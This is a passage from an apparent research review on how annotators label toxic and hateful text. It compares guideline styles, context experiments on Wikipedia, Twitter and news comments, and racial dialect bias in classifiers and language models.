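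*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) had annotators read a whole conversation and compare eight possible answers. Some questions asked about the annotators' own preferences, such as which chatbot they would want to talk to again, while another asked which answers had most likely made the user feel positive. Separating these questions is an easy improvement on asking only which answer is better, though annotators still have to guess how someone they don't know felt.

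*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) describes how the AI company Cohere labelled pairs of answers for safety. Specialist annotators wrote 576 requests, and trained annotators used a detailed rubric to decide which of two answers to a request was safer. Cohere's definition of toxicity excludes historical references, fictional targets and "obvious jokes", among other things. Its definition of misinformation covers debunked stories that people spread on purpose to advance a harmful agenda.

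Exceptions like these sensibly address the complaint that labelling ignores context, but annotators need context to apply them. The hang-up reply in Menini's study is obviously a joke only when read with the tweet it answered. Whether someone spread a conspiracy theory on purpose is likewise a fact about the person rather than the text. Cohere also encouraged annotators to choose the better-quality answer when two were equally safe, so some answers labelled "safer" may only be better written.

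Annotators increasingly check labels that a machine has already assigned. In *Not What, But How* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer Reddit posts, two annotators each saw a post, the name of its forum, the AI answer and a model judge's label for one feature of the answer. They marked the label correct or incorrect. The forum's name is useful context because the same question can call for different answers in a forum for doctors and one for worried parents.

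| Guideline | Who wrote the text, and for whom | Why | What came before | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments: Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Not given | Not given | The previous comment and thread title for some annotators, nothing for others | Supplied definition, addressed to "you" |
| Hateful tweets: Tonneau and colleagues | A Twitter user with a known language or country | Not given | Single tweets, some of them replies | Strict supplied rules |
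| InstructGPT answers: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | An AI model, for a user who could be anywhere | Annotator infers it from the request | Whatever the request contains | Supplied criteria, then "best judgment" |
| Chatbot answers: *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | An AI model, for the annotator | Annotator makes up the purpose | The annotator's own conversation | Mostly the annotator's intuition |
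| Answers in conversations: *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* | An AI model, for "the User" | Annotator infers it from the conversation | The full conversation | Own reaction, and a separate guess about the user's |
| Safer of two answers: Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | An unnamed AI model, for a safety specialist | Not given, but there are exceptions for history, fiction and jokes | The request | Supplied rubric |
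| Machine labels for answers: *Not What, But How* | An unnamed AI model, for a Reddit user | Annotator infers it from the post | The post and its forum's name | Supplied instructions, applied to an existing label |

The guidelines for AI answers generally give annotators more context than those for comments and tweets, but this is mostly earlier text. None of the seven tells annotators why a real user wrote something, and often nobody on the project knew.

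### One rule or many opinions

The guidelines also differ in whose standard annotators should use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to annotating data for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators record their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, annotators apply one belief that the guideline sets out, whether or not they share it.

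Röttger's team thinks either approach can be right, depending on the purpose. They criticise projects that never choose between them, because the resulting labels neither record the range of opinions nor follow a policy consistently. Of 11 English datasets on hate speech and other abuse, they rated four as descriptive to some degree, five as prescriptive and two as neither. They rated Founta's dataset as moderately prescriptive because her team defined each label in detail and revised the list to raise agreement, but did not publish comprehensive guidelines.

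To show the contrast, Röttger's team split 60 British annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 tweets. The tweets were hard cases, since an older project's annotators had split two to one on each of them. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second group said whether it met "the criteria for hate speech"; they had detailed guidelines to consult and were asked to ignore their own feelings. The third group got the second group's question with only a short definition, defining hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to it.

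| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The first and last kappas are low relative to their percentage agreement because most labels in those groups were the same, which raises the agreement expected by chance. In the personal-opinion group, chance agreement was about 67%, calculated from the published figures.

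Detailed rules produced agreement, but a short definition did not. People given only the definition disagreed about much the same tweets as the personal-opinion group, so they seem to have used their own views. This matters for older datasets, because many were labelled by annotators who had little more than a definition.

The result also gives defenders of context-free labelling a good argument. Nobody in the experiment saw the conversation around a tweet, and all three groups had to imagine coming across it on social media. If people disagreed mainly because they imagined different situations, better rules should not have removed so much of the disagreement, so perhaps most of it came from different standards.

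Another possible explanation is that detailed rules lead everyone to fill the gap in the same way. Suppose a guideline tells annotators to treat a certain insult as hateful unless the tweet itself shows that the speakers are friends. If a friend uses the insult in a tweet that doesn't show the friendship, twenty annotators will agree that it is hateful, and all twenty will be wrong about what happened. A kappa of 0.78 fits both explanations. Röttger's team measured agreement but had no record of the tweet writers' intentions to compare the labels with.

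### The case for supplied rules

Agreement still matters, because a social media company has to treat similar posts alike, and a user whose post is removed can fairly complain if another moderator would have left it up. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation. When annotators apply a single rule, their disagreements also help the team find mistakes. Either an annotator misapplied the guideline or the guideline was unclear, and the team can correct whichever it was. Under a descriptive guideline, the team can't easily tell a sincere minority opinion from a mistake.

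Rules also make it possible to hold someone to account. Röttger and colleagues point out that people can read a written rule, see which belief it contains and object to it, which they cannot do with the unstated preferences of several hundred annotators. But the rules have to be public. The public learned of 300 pages of Facebook's moderation guidelines in 2021 because a whistleblower passed them on.

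Another good reason to have annotators follow a policy is that a platform has the right to set its own rules. It can be stricter than its users would like, just as a café owner can ban swearing that most customers don't mind. Annotators who replaced the policy with their own reading of each conversation would be making rules that nobody had asked them to make. The platform's right to set rules doesn't determine what the policy should be, and Röttger's team warns that a company may overlook minority views if it writes the rules without involving the people they affect.

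None of this requires hiding the conversation from annotators. A policy can allow quotation, reclaimed slurs or teasing between friends, and annotators need context to tell whether such an exception applies. The Contextual Abuse Dataset, one of the two datasets that Röttger's team rated as most prescriptive, had annotators follow very detailed rules and settle disagreements through expert-led discussion. Asking annotators for their opinions doesn't restore context either if they see only the tweet. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), which discusses research that keeps annotators' disagreements, treats labelling out of context and dismissing disagreement as separate problems.

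Röttger's team accepts that even long rules leave annotators some gaps to fill, and notes that legal definitions of hate speech also leave room for interpretation. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for companies that commission labels, warns that too many steps make it harder for annotators to get started. It also tells clients to expect changes, because they will find inconsistencies once the work begins. Labels from the first week may therefore follow a somewhat different rule from those made a month later.

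### How annotators learn the expected answer

Annotators learn what a client wants through screening and training as well as from the guideline. OpenAI chose its annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, looking for about 75% agreement on which texts were sensitive and about 75% on which answers were better. Tonneau's team had its annotators label practice sets of 100 posts until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.7. Both are reasonable ways to find people who understand the task, but they also mean that agreement in the finished dataset partly reflects whom the team hired and how it trained them. A candidate who read sensitive texts differently from OpenAI's researchers, even with good reason, was less likely to get the job.

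Checks continue during the work on crowdwork platforms, where requesters often mix in test questions that they already have answers to and remove annotators who get too many wrong. On some platforms, requesters can also reject finished work and refuse to pay for it.

Imagine an annotator who gets the hang-up reply and suspects that it is a joke. They also think that the requester probably expects "abusive", because of the swear word, and they can't tell whether this is a test question. Let t be the chance that it is one, q the chance that the expected answer is "abusive", and L the loss from a wrong answer. Then:

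expected loss from answering "not abusive" = t × q × L

expected loss from answering "abusive" = t × (1 − q) × L

Whenever q is above one half, "abusive" is the safer choice, even if the annotator is fairly sure that nobody was abused. The annotator's own opinion matters only as a clue to what the requester thinks. Real people are less calculating, and many would give their honest view. Careful requesters also use only clear-cut items as tests. But since the tests are hidden, an annotator who worries about them has a reason to guess the requester's view on difficult items too.

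Paying per item adds time pressure. At Founta's starting rate of five cents for ten tweets, an annotator who wanted to earn six dollars an hour would have had to label 1,200 tweets an hour, or one every three seconds. An annotator working at that speed could notice a swear word but would hardly have time to read a thread. In trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that annotators who got more of the preceding conversation tended to ignore it completely, so the team showed less and added a question about the previous comment. The annotators may have been in a hurry, or they may have found the earlier comments irrelevant.

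Anthropic's early project avoided some of these pressures. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company selected annotators by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring how often they agreed with anyone, assuming that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. Some were paid by the hour, though about 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where pay is normally per task. The researchers later found that their own choices matched the annotators' only about 63% of the time, which they called poor agreement.

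With two answers to choose from, 63% agreement is not far above the 50% expected by chance. One explanation is careless work, and the researchers noticed that annotators often preferred answers with broken web links. Another is that the annotators had written the requests and knew what they wanted, while the researchers were reading someone else's conversation. The annotators were also free to use their own intuitions, which may have differed from the researchers'. The figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows how much two groups can differ when nobody has trained or selected them to agree.

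### What workers and project teams report

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 annotation papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the studies it cites, annotators often say that clients discourage subjective answers, and that departing from the instructions can lead to rejected payments and platform-wide penalties. The review describes workers in poorer countries who set aside their own cultural understanding and try to guess "what the requester wants". Because of norms at home, some women there do the work in secret, on cheap computers. An annotator in that position can't easily risk a dispute with a client about what a sentence means.

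In their fieldwork on image labelling, Milagros Miceli and colleagues describe the same pressure inside annotation companies. The client chooses the categories, which reach workers through instructions and quality checks. Workers who think a category doesn't fit have little say in changing it. Even if they have doubts about an item, it goes back to the client under one of the client's own labels.

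The accounts that Munir and colleagues collected suggest that some annotators adjust some answers to get paid. They go further and conclude that consensus among annotators is largely manufactured, because clients refuse to pay for dissent, but a review of interviews can't show how many labels this affects. They also cite a finding that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised material. They attribute the difference to the volunteers' motivation in one place and to their first-hand experience of the subject in another. If experience explains the difference, the figure isn't evidence about the effect of pay.

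Some annotators are content with the arrangement. OpenAI surveyed its contractors anonymously, and 19 answered. All of them said the instructions made their task clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. The employer ran the survey and answering was voluntary, so unhappy contractors may not have responded. The contractors had also passed a selection test and could talk to the researchers, unlike the anonymous crowdworkers in much of the fieldwork. Annotators who can ask questions have less need to guess, but their task is still to find out what the client wants.

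Kapania, Taylor and Wang, in *A hunt for the Snark*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. Many had thoughtful views about why it matters who the annotators are, but they rarely planned their datasets with this in mind. They blamed practical obstacles, including how little they could see of how annotators were hired. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* quotes them as finding that practitioners treated diversity as variability "to be corrected or technically resolved". On a project that treats diversity this way, an annotator who understands a dialect or an in-joke better than the others would look like a source of error.

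According to Munir and colleagues, project teams do not record the small decisions that annotators make, such as what to do with an item that almost fits a label. In the data, a guess about what the client wants therefore looks the same as an honest judgment.

### Checking a machine's label

Annotators who check machine labels see a suggested answer before they start. Munir and colleagues report that people are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. In *Not What, But How*, annotators could mark a label "correct" or "incorrect". If two labels were both defensible, "correct" would be a fair verdict on either, so the result does not show which one the annotators would have chosen themselves. They did work separately before meeting to settle their differences, which kept them from influencing each other's initial verdicts.

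Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators, by contrast, labelled pairs of answers on their own, and the researchers compared their majority votes with the choices of 11 model judges. The judges' choices matched the majority votes 62% to 71% of the time. The judges received the same question as the annotators and a couple of examples, but not the training or the detailed rubric, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in instructions. A team that replaces people with a model judge has to decide how much of the annotators' training to put into the judge's prompt, including what they learned from feedback that nobody wrote down.

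### What would have happened otherwise

Guidelines are good evidence of what a team wanted, and interviews of what annotators worry about. Neither can show how much the labels would have changed if annotators had seen more context or been freer to say what they thought. An annotator who remembers guessing what the client wanted may have done so on one item in five or one in five hundred, and an honest annotator may give the same label with or without the conversation.

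Röttger's experiment comes closer, because the team changed the instructions and kept the tweets the same. But it measured the effect of the rules, and every group saw the tweets without the surrounding conversation. Measuring the effect of that missing context requires a design like that of Menini's team, in which only some annotators see the preceding conversation.

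## Experiments that show annotators the surrounding conversation

Several teams have given annotators the same texts with and without the preceding conversation and counted how many labels changed. Some labels would change even without a difference in context, because two sets of three people who see exactly the same thing will sometimes reach different majorities.

### Wikipedia comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 250 random comments from the Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, and a separate group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people from each group judged every comment, and the team averaged and rounded their answers into one label.

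Annotators judged 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it. Context changed the judgment on 13 comments, making nine toxic and four no longer toxic. One editor had written only "Pigs Are People Too" and a pun on "avant-garde", which looked harmless until annotators saw that it answered a question about what to do if a user was a lesbian. Another comment, about burning gay people, seemed toxic until annotators saw that its writer was asking how someone might interpret a flame on a gay pride emblem.

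Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in toxicity. The changed labels alone are weaker evidence, since 13 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 13% of the time. The groups were also small (19 people saw context and 23 didn't), so a few strict annotators could have shifted the result.

In a larger test, crowdworkers again labelled more comments toxic when they saw context, 151 of 10,000 compared with 59 of another 10,000 shown without it. Because the two sets contained different comments, the results don't identify which labels context would have changed. Annotators who saw context were also asked whether the previous comment was more or less toxic, which may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

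### Tweets

Menini and colleagues got the opposite result. Their workers first labelled 8,018 tweets shown with all the earlier tweets the team could retrieve. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets alone. Workers judged 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them alone and 800 (10%) when they also saw the earlier tweets.

Swearing accounts for much of the difference. The team checked each tweet against a list of swear words and measured the correlation between swearing and the label "abusive", where 0 means no link and 1 means the two always occur together. It was 0.77 for tweets judged alone and 0.39 for tweets judged in context. In one exchange, a user promised to stop using an insulting word for women, and the reply cheerfully used the same word to agree. In another, a tweet reported a university trustee's grudging remark about the victims of a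 convicted child abuser, and someone mocked the trustee by replying with feigned outrage that those victims were "the worst", which reads as a vicious attack on the victims when the first tweet is missing.

A correlation of 0.77 suggests that many annotators reacted to the words without imagining a situation, but the correlation would be the same if they had imagined a quarrel whenever they saw a swear word.

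Menini and colleagues also observe that tweets with more context were less often abusive. But those tweets were already milder when workers saw them alone:

| Earlier tweets available | Abusive when judged alone | Abusive when judged in context | Share of abusive labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14% | 6% | 56% |

The losses in the last column are net of the labels that tweets gained. Context lowered the abusive share by about eight percentage points in every row. It removed a larger proportion of the abusive labels in longer threads, but the experiment can't show that length was the reason, since long and short threads may contain different kinds of conversation.

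The sample probably exaggerates how often context excuses a tweet. When the team returned to Twitter to collect the threads, 55% of the tweets that Founta's workers had labelled as not abusive were still available, but fewer than 40% of those labelled abusive were. Users had deleted some of the missing tweets, and Twitter had suspended the accounts behind others. If the worst abuse was more likely to disappear, jokes between friends would make up a larger share of the remaining abusive tweets than of the original set.

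### News comments and graded scores

Most of the Wikipedia team returned to the question a year later with more data. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, a collection of discussions on news sites. Annotators on an earlier project had labelled these comments without context. Xenos and colleagues had five new annotators judge each one with the previous comment in view.

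Each comment's score was the share of its annotators who found it toxic. With context, the score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. For example, 37% of annotators found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic alone, while 80% found it toxic as a reply to "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." But when the team converted the scores to toxic or non-toxic labels, 94.7% of the labels were the same with and without context.

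Graded scores reflect small shifts in opinion that a yes-or-no label misses, but they also reflect chance. The score of five annotators moves in steps of 20 percentage points and the score of ten in steps of 10, so one dissenter among ten produces a score that five people can't. Suppose every annotator has a 3% chance of calling a comment toxic, whether or not they see the context. If ten people judge each comment alone and five judge it in context, the score will be lower with context for about 23% of comments and higher for about 14%, even though context has no effect. With four people judging alone instead of ten, the figures are about 11% and 13%.

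Xenos and colleagues state that ten annotators had judged each comment alone. But Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that most of the 1.25 million comments they worked with from the collection had four annotators, and some had many more. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 24.3% and 9.6% is due to context.

This problem affects majority labels less. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic. By their count of 9,903 of the same comments, 7.2% were toxic according to the original annotators, but only 1.2% were according to annotators who saw the previous comment. At least 6% of the labels therefore changed, slightly more than the 5.3% that Xenos and colleagues report, so the two papers must have used different cutoffs for toxicity.

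Context may not explain all of this large drop. The annotators who saw it were different people, whom Xenos and colleagues had chosen for their high accuracy on other tasks and recruited from seven English-speaking countries. And if a comment is labeled toxic when two of four annotators call it toxic, but a group of five requires three, the rule itself makes toxic labels rarer in the group of five.

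### How many of the changes context explains

None of the three teams had another group relabel the texts without context, which would have shown how many labels change by chance. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-read 1,070 of Menini's tweets whose label had changed. They found that 55% needed context to judge, and that the other changes came from annotators' errors or arbitrary choices. This estimate rests on the re-readers' own judgment, but it suggests that context does not explain every changed label.

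Of the 1,070 changes, 81% were from toxic to non-toxic. This agrees with Menini's totals. The number of abusive labels fell by 672, so if 1,070 labels changed, 871 tweets must have lost the label and 199 must have gained it, and 871 is 81% of 1,070. The effect of context can then look small or large, depending on what one divides by:

share of all labels that changed = 1,070 / 8,018 = 13%

share of abusive labels that disappeared = 871 / 1,472 = 59%

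The percentages differ so much because most tweets were harmless in both conditions. If context was needed for 55% of the changes in each direction, it accounts for the loss of about 479 abusive labels, or roughly one in three. This estimate is more cautious than 59%, but it is still a large share of the tweets that a filter trained on the labels would learn to hide.

In the smaller Wikipedia experiment, too, only 5% of the labels changed, but 20 comments were labeled toxic in at least one condition and only seven in both. Of the 16 comments that annotators labeled toxic in context, nine were labeled non-toxic without it. The share of news comments labeled toxic fell from 7.2% to 1.2%, so at least five in six of the original toxic labels disappeared, whatever the reason. About 95% of labels in these datasets stay the same, but most of them belong to comments that nobody would have thought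 of removing.

### Why the results point in different directions

Wikipedia annotators who saw the previous comment found more comments toxic, in both the small test and the large one. Xenos and colleagues, describing this earlier work of their own, say the annotators found fewer, and write that their new result is "consistent with" it. Menini and colleagues describe the Wikipedia result correctly and note that their own contradicts it.

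| Experiment | Texts | Context shown | People in the two conditions | Toxic or abusive alone | Toxic or abusive in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small test | 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | Separate groups | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, large test | 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half in each condition | Previous comment and title | Groups that could overlap | 0.6% | 1.5% |
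| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets found | Same pool, three months apart | 18% | 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues, as counted by Yue and Vance | 9,903 news comments | Previous comment | Different projects | 7.2% | 1.2% |

Sampling may explain much of the disagreement, because the share of comments that start out labeled toxic determines how many can lose the label and how many can gain it. In the small Wikipedia test, 11 comments could lose the label and 239 could gain it. Among Menini's tweets, 1,472 could lose it, partly because Founta's team had added tweets with offensive words to the original collection.

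Let *b* be the share of texts that annotators call toxic when they see them alone, *l* the share of those that lose the label in context, and *g* the share of the other texts that gain it. Then:

change in the toxic share = g × (1 − b) − l × b

In Menini's tweets, context removed the toxic label from 59% of the toxic tweets (*l*) and added it to 3.0% of the non-toxic ones (*g*). At those rates, the two changes cancel out when about 5% of a collection is labeled toxic without context (*b*). Context would raise the total number of toxic labels if *b* were lower and reduce it if *b* were higher. All four rows of the table fit this pattern. Context may work the same way on Wikipedia, where it turned 3.8% of the non-toxic comments toxic, close to the rate on Twitter.

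This calculation is rough because the rates may differ between websites and include annotators' errors. It also gets the size of the drop for news comments wrong, predicting a fall from 7.2% to about 6%. Other differences between the experiments must matter too. Friends swear at each other on Twitter, but few Wikipedia editors do this. Editors are supposed to be civil, and may express contempt in ways that annotators can recognize only by reading the previous comment. Annotators who see just one previous comment will also miss a joke that began several messages earlier.

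Each team's choice of annotators had drawbacks. Using separate groups prevents annotators from remembering their earlier answers, but one group may be stricter than the other. Menini's team reduced that risk by returning to the same pool of workers, but everyone labelled the tweets with context first, so any change in the workers' habits over three months cannot be separated from the effect of context. A better design would randomly decide which texts each person sees in context and repeat some texts without context as a check.

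### Finding the items that need context

If context changes only some labels, a project could save money by showing it only where it matters. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, proposed training a program to find such texts. The study of 10,000 news comments developed the idea with a context-sensitivity score:

δ = share of annotators who call the comment toxic alone − share who call it toxic in context

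If 60% of annotators find a comment toxic on its own and none find it toxic in context, its δ is 0.6. The δ is negative when context makes a comment look worse, as with the "tattle tale" comment, which has a δ of about −0.43.

Xenos and colleagues trained four programs to predict δ from the words of a comment, and the one based on BERT did best. Adding the previous comment did not improve the predictions. The team suggests that a comment's own words often show that it depends on context, as with a reply that consists only of "NO!!". If so, a project can identify such comments before it collects any threads.

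To test this, the team had the BERT program choose 250 comments from the full collection of two million and compared them with 250 random ones. By the team's measure, 99 of the chosen comments (39.6%) were context-sensitive, against 43 of the random ones (17.2%). Annotators also said more often for the chosen comments than for the random ones that the previous comment had helped them judge. The 17.2% for random comments is much higher than the 5.3% of binary labels that changed, because the measure counts shifts in the score too small to change a majority.

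The method is better at finding comments that look toxic alone but are harmless in context than at finding insults that look polite alone. The team counts a comment as context-sensitive only if its toxicity score falls by more than a threshold in context, so the test doesn't measure whether the program finds covert insults. A project that relied on the program could correct many false alarms and still leave annotators without the context they need to recognise these insults.

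The program could also help after labelling, by picking out threads for human moderators to open. This would suit a platform where having moderators read every conversation is too expensive, as long as they could still open other threads.

### Whether classifiers benefit from context

In the early experiments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested whether classifiers improve when they receive the previous comment, and found no evidence that they do. They measured how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. BERT reached 75.9% when it was trained on labels made without context and did not receive the previous comment. It reached between 73.3% and 74.6% when it was trained on labels made in context, received the previous comment as input, or both. Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when they added the previous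 comment to the text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The team's explanation is that comments whose label depends on context were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the scores much. Each test also used only about 2,000 comments, around 30 of them toxic, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The later study of news comments supports the team's explanation. Giving Perspective the previous comment made no visible difference over all 10,000 comments, but it clearly reduced Perspective's errors on those whose toxicity score had shifted by at least 20 percentage points.

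Menini's team measured classifier performance with F1, which combines the share of abusive tweets a classifier finds with the share of tweets it flags that are abusive. For the abusive class, BERT scored 0.83 on tweets workers had labelled alone and at most 0.57 on tweets they had labelled in context, when BERT also received the earlier tweets as input. Training on equal numbers of abusive tweets did not close the gap.

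*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, a 2025 paper, cites this result as evidence that added context often has little effect on classifiers or harms their performance. The paper is right that context needs careful selection, but Menini's team never tested how well a classifier without the earlier tweets could predict the labels annotators made with them. The result therefore shows that labels made in context are harder to predict, which is unsurprising because a swear word alone no longer determines the label. It doesn't show that the classifier would have done better without the earlier tweets. The paper's review of earlier work also lists gains of two to six points in F1 from adding article titles, usernames or earlier comments.

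More recent work suggests that how a classifier receives the conversation matters. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) used the Contextual Abuse Dataset. The dataset's annotators had read whole Reddit threads and recorded whether context was critical to their decision. It was critical for a third of the abusive comments. One of these comments, "No u", came in a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult.

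Nouri and colleagues compared classifiers that saw only the comment, classifiers that read the thread as one long text, and a classifier that represented each comment separately and recorded which comment replied to which. Average F1 was 0.745 for the comment alone, 0.742 for the long text and 0.762 for the classifier that recorded replies. That classifier found 74% of the abusive comments that depended on context, against 71% for the classifier without context. It also found more of the abusive comments that did not depend on context, 84% against 82%, so some of the improvement may not have come from understanding the context better.

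According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (November 2026), most detection systems still classify single comments without the surrounding conversation.

### Language models that see the conversation

Modern language models can read a whole thread without special engineering, but their labels still do not match those of people who read it. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for posts about eight social groups, first with each post alone and then with it placed between an earlier comment and a follow-up. GPT-4o wrote a harmful and a harmless version of this context for each post, and the team discarded the poor ones.

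Context tended to change labels from non-toxic to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to non-toxic for posts about the other five groups. Annotators were reacting to comments that a model wrote to be harmful or harmless, so the results show that context can change labels but not how often it does on a real website.

All the models that Suvarna and colleagues tested in context were less accurate on those posts than on the whole test set. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 67.9% to 64.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 69.2% to 65.2%. A classifier the team trained on its own data fell by less than one point, from 75.2% to 74.5%. Training a model on labels made in context may therefore help more than just adding context to its input, although this classifier also had the advantage of training on the same kind of posts and annotators as the test set.

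Yue and Vance had seven newer language models label news comments and found that all of them too often treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 called a reply toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

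Replies deeper in a thread use "you" more, and Haiku's results wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth. Including the previous comment increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level, measured against the human labels. The comment should have helped Haiku identify ordinary replies, because people often say "you" to the person they are answering. For the larger model Claude Sonnet 5.5, the error was about 1.4 points with or without the previous comment. In a separate test without the previous comment, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also made the error larger.

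Seeing the previous comment affected people and Haiku in opposite ways. Annotators who saw it judged replies to toxic comments toxic 3.4 times as often as replies to civil ones. For annotators who judged each comment alone, the ratio was 2.5. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.2 when it received the previous comment. Among replies that people had judged toxic, it flagged 69% of those that followed a toxic comment and 73% of those that followed a civil one. A project that replaces its annotators with a model therefore can't assume that adding the thread will change the model's judgments in the way it changes people's.

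### How much of a thread annotators can read

The Wikipedia team noticed in its trials that crowdworkers tend to ignore long threads. If workers in the other experiments also skipped part of a thread, they judged without some of the context they were shown, and those experiments underestimate the effect context would have on someone who read everything. Menini's workers must have read at least some of the earlier tweets, given how many labels changed, but nobody measured how much they read.

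A short extract can omit the comment needed to judge a reply. In the thread that contained "No u", the homophobic insult was three steps away, and Nouri's classifiers labelled the reply as abusive only when their input included comments at least that far away. An annotator who saw only the previous comment would have had the same difficulty.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) describe a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. They considered it impractical to have annotators read dozens of comments, so they divided each discussion into chains of replies, with at least three comments and ideally five. Annotators saw the original post and a whole chain with one comment highlighted, and could often see how people had responded to that comment. But each comment could belong to only one chain. When a discussion branched, a later chain could begin in the middle of the conversation,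 without the comments that its first message answered.

The Contextual Abuse Dataset shows that annotators can work with more of the conversation. Its 12 trained annotators had access to everything earlier in the thread, but they labelled about 25,000 comments, a quarter of the number of tweets that Founta's crowdworkers labelled. Even a complete thread often doesn't show whether the writer belongs to the group that a word refers to, so researchers have tested the effect of that information separately.

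## Experiments that tell annotators who is speaking

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that outsiders have used against them, which means they use it among themselves to show affection, pride or solidarity. The slur still hurts when an outsider uses it as an insult, so its force depends partly on the speaker, which makes it a case of indexicality. An annotator who sees only a one-line greeting containing the slur can't tell whether the writer is greeting a friend or abusing a stranger.

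Dialect causes a similar problem. Many African Americans speak African American English, and some also write it on social media to signal a cultural identity. It includes everyday expressions that other Americans may take as rude. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested such expressions on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and a version with a reclaimed slur in place of "bro" scored 90%.

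### Offensive labels and African American English

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used datasets, Founta's and one that Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. Davidson's contains about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The datasets don't give the writers' race, so Sap's team used a program that estimates from a tweet's vocabulary how likely it is to be in African American English. Earlier researchers had built the program from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data about the people who lived there.

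The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled the dialect, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive or abusive. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in Davidson's dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in Founta's. The correlation with hate labels was much weaker, at 0.14 in Founta's dataset and slightly below zero in Davidson's.

This correlation could arise without any mistake by the annotators if the tweets in the dialect really were ruder. Davidson's team found tweets by searching for terms from an online list of hate-speech vocabulary, so many harmless tweets in the dialect would never have entered the dataset. To check whether any single word explained the correlations, Sap and colleagues recalculated them without the tweets that contained it, one word at a time. All the correlations held except the one with "hateful" in Founta's dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the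 tweets that contained reclaimed forms of the n-word. Several words together could still explain the other correlations.

Sap's team then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on Davidson's data wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, which the program associates with white Americans. The classifier trained on Founta's data wrongly flagged 26.0% of tweets in the dialect and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

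Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The classifier trained on Davidson's data was right about 94.3% of the tweets in the dialect and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Its accuracy on the dialect was high despite the many false alarms because annotators had labelled almost all of those tweets offensive. The classifier got 5.7% of the tweets in the dialect wrong, and it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive ones, so at most 5.7 / 46.3 = 12% of the tweets in the dialect were inoffensive. Its training data included few harmless tweets in the dialect, probably in part because of the search terms.

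The 46.3% figure also depends on the annotators' labels being correct. If they mislabeled some harmless tweets as offensive, flagging those tweets counted as correct, and the classifier's real false alarm rate was higher.

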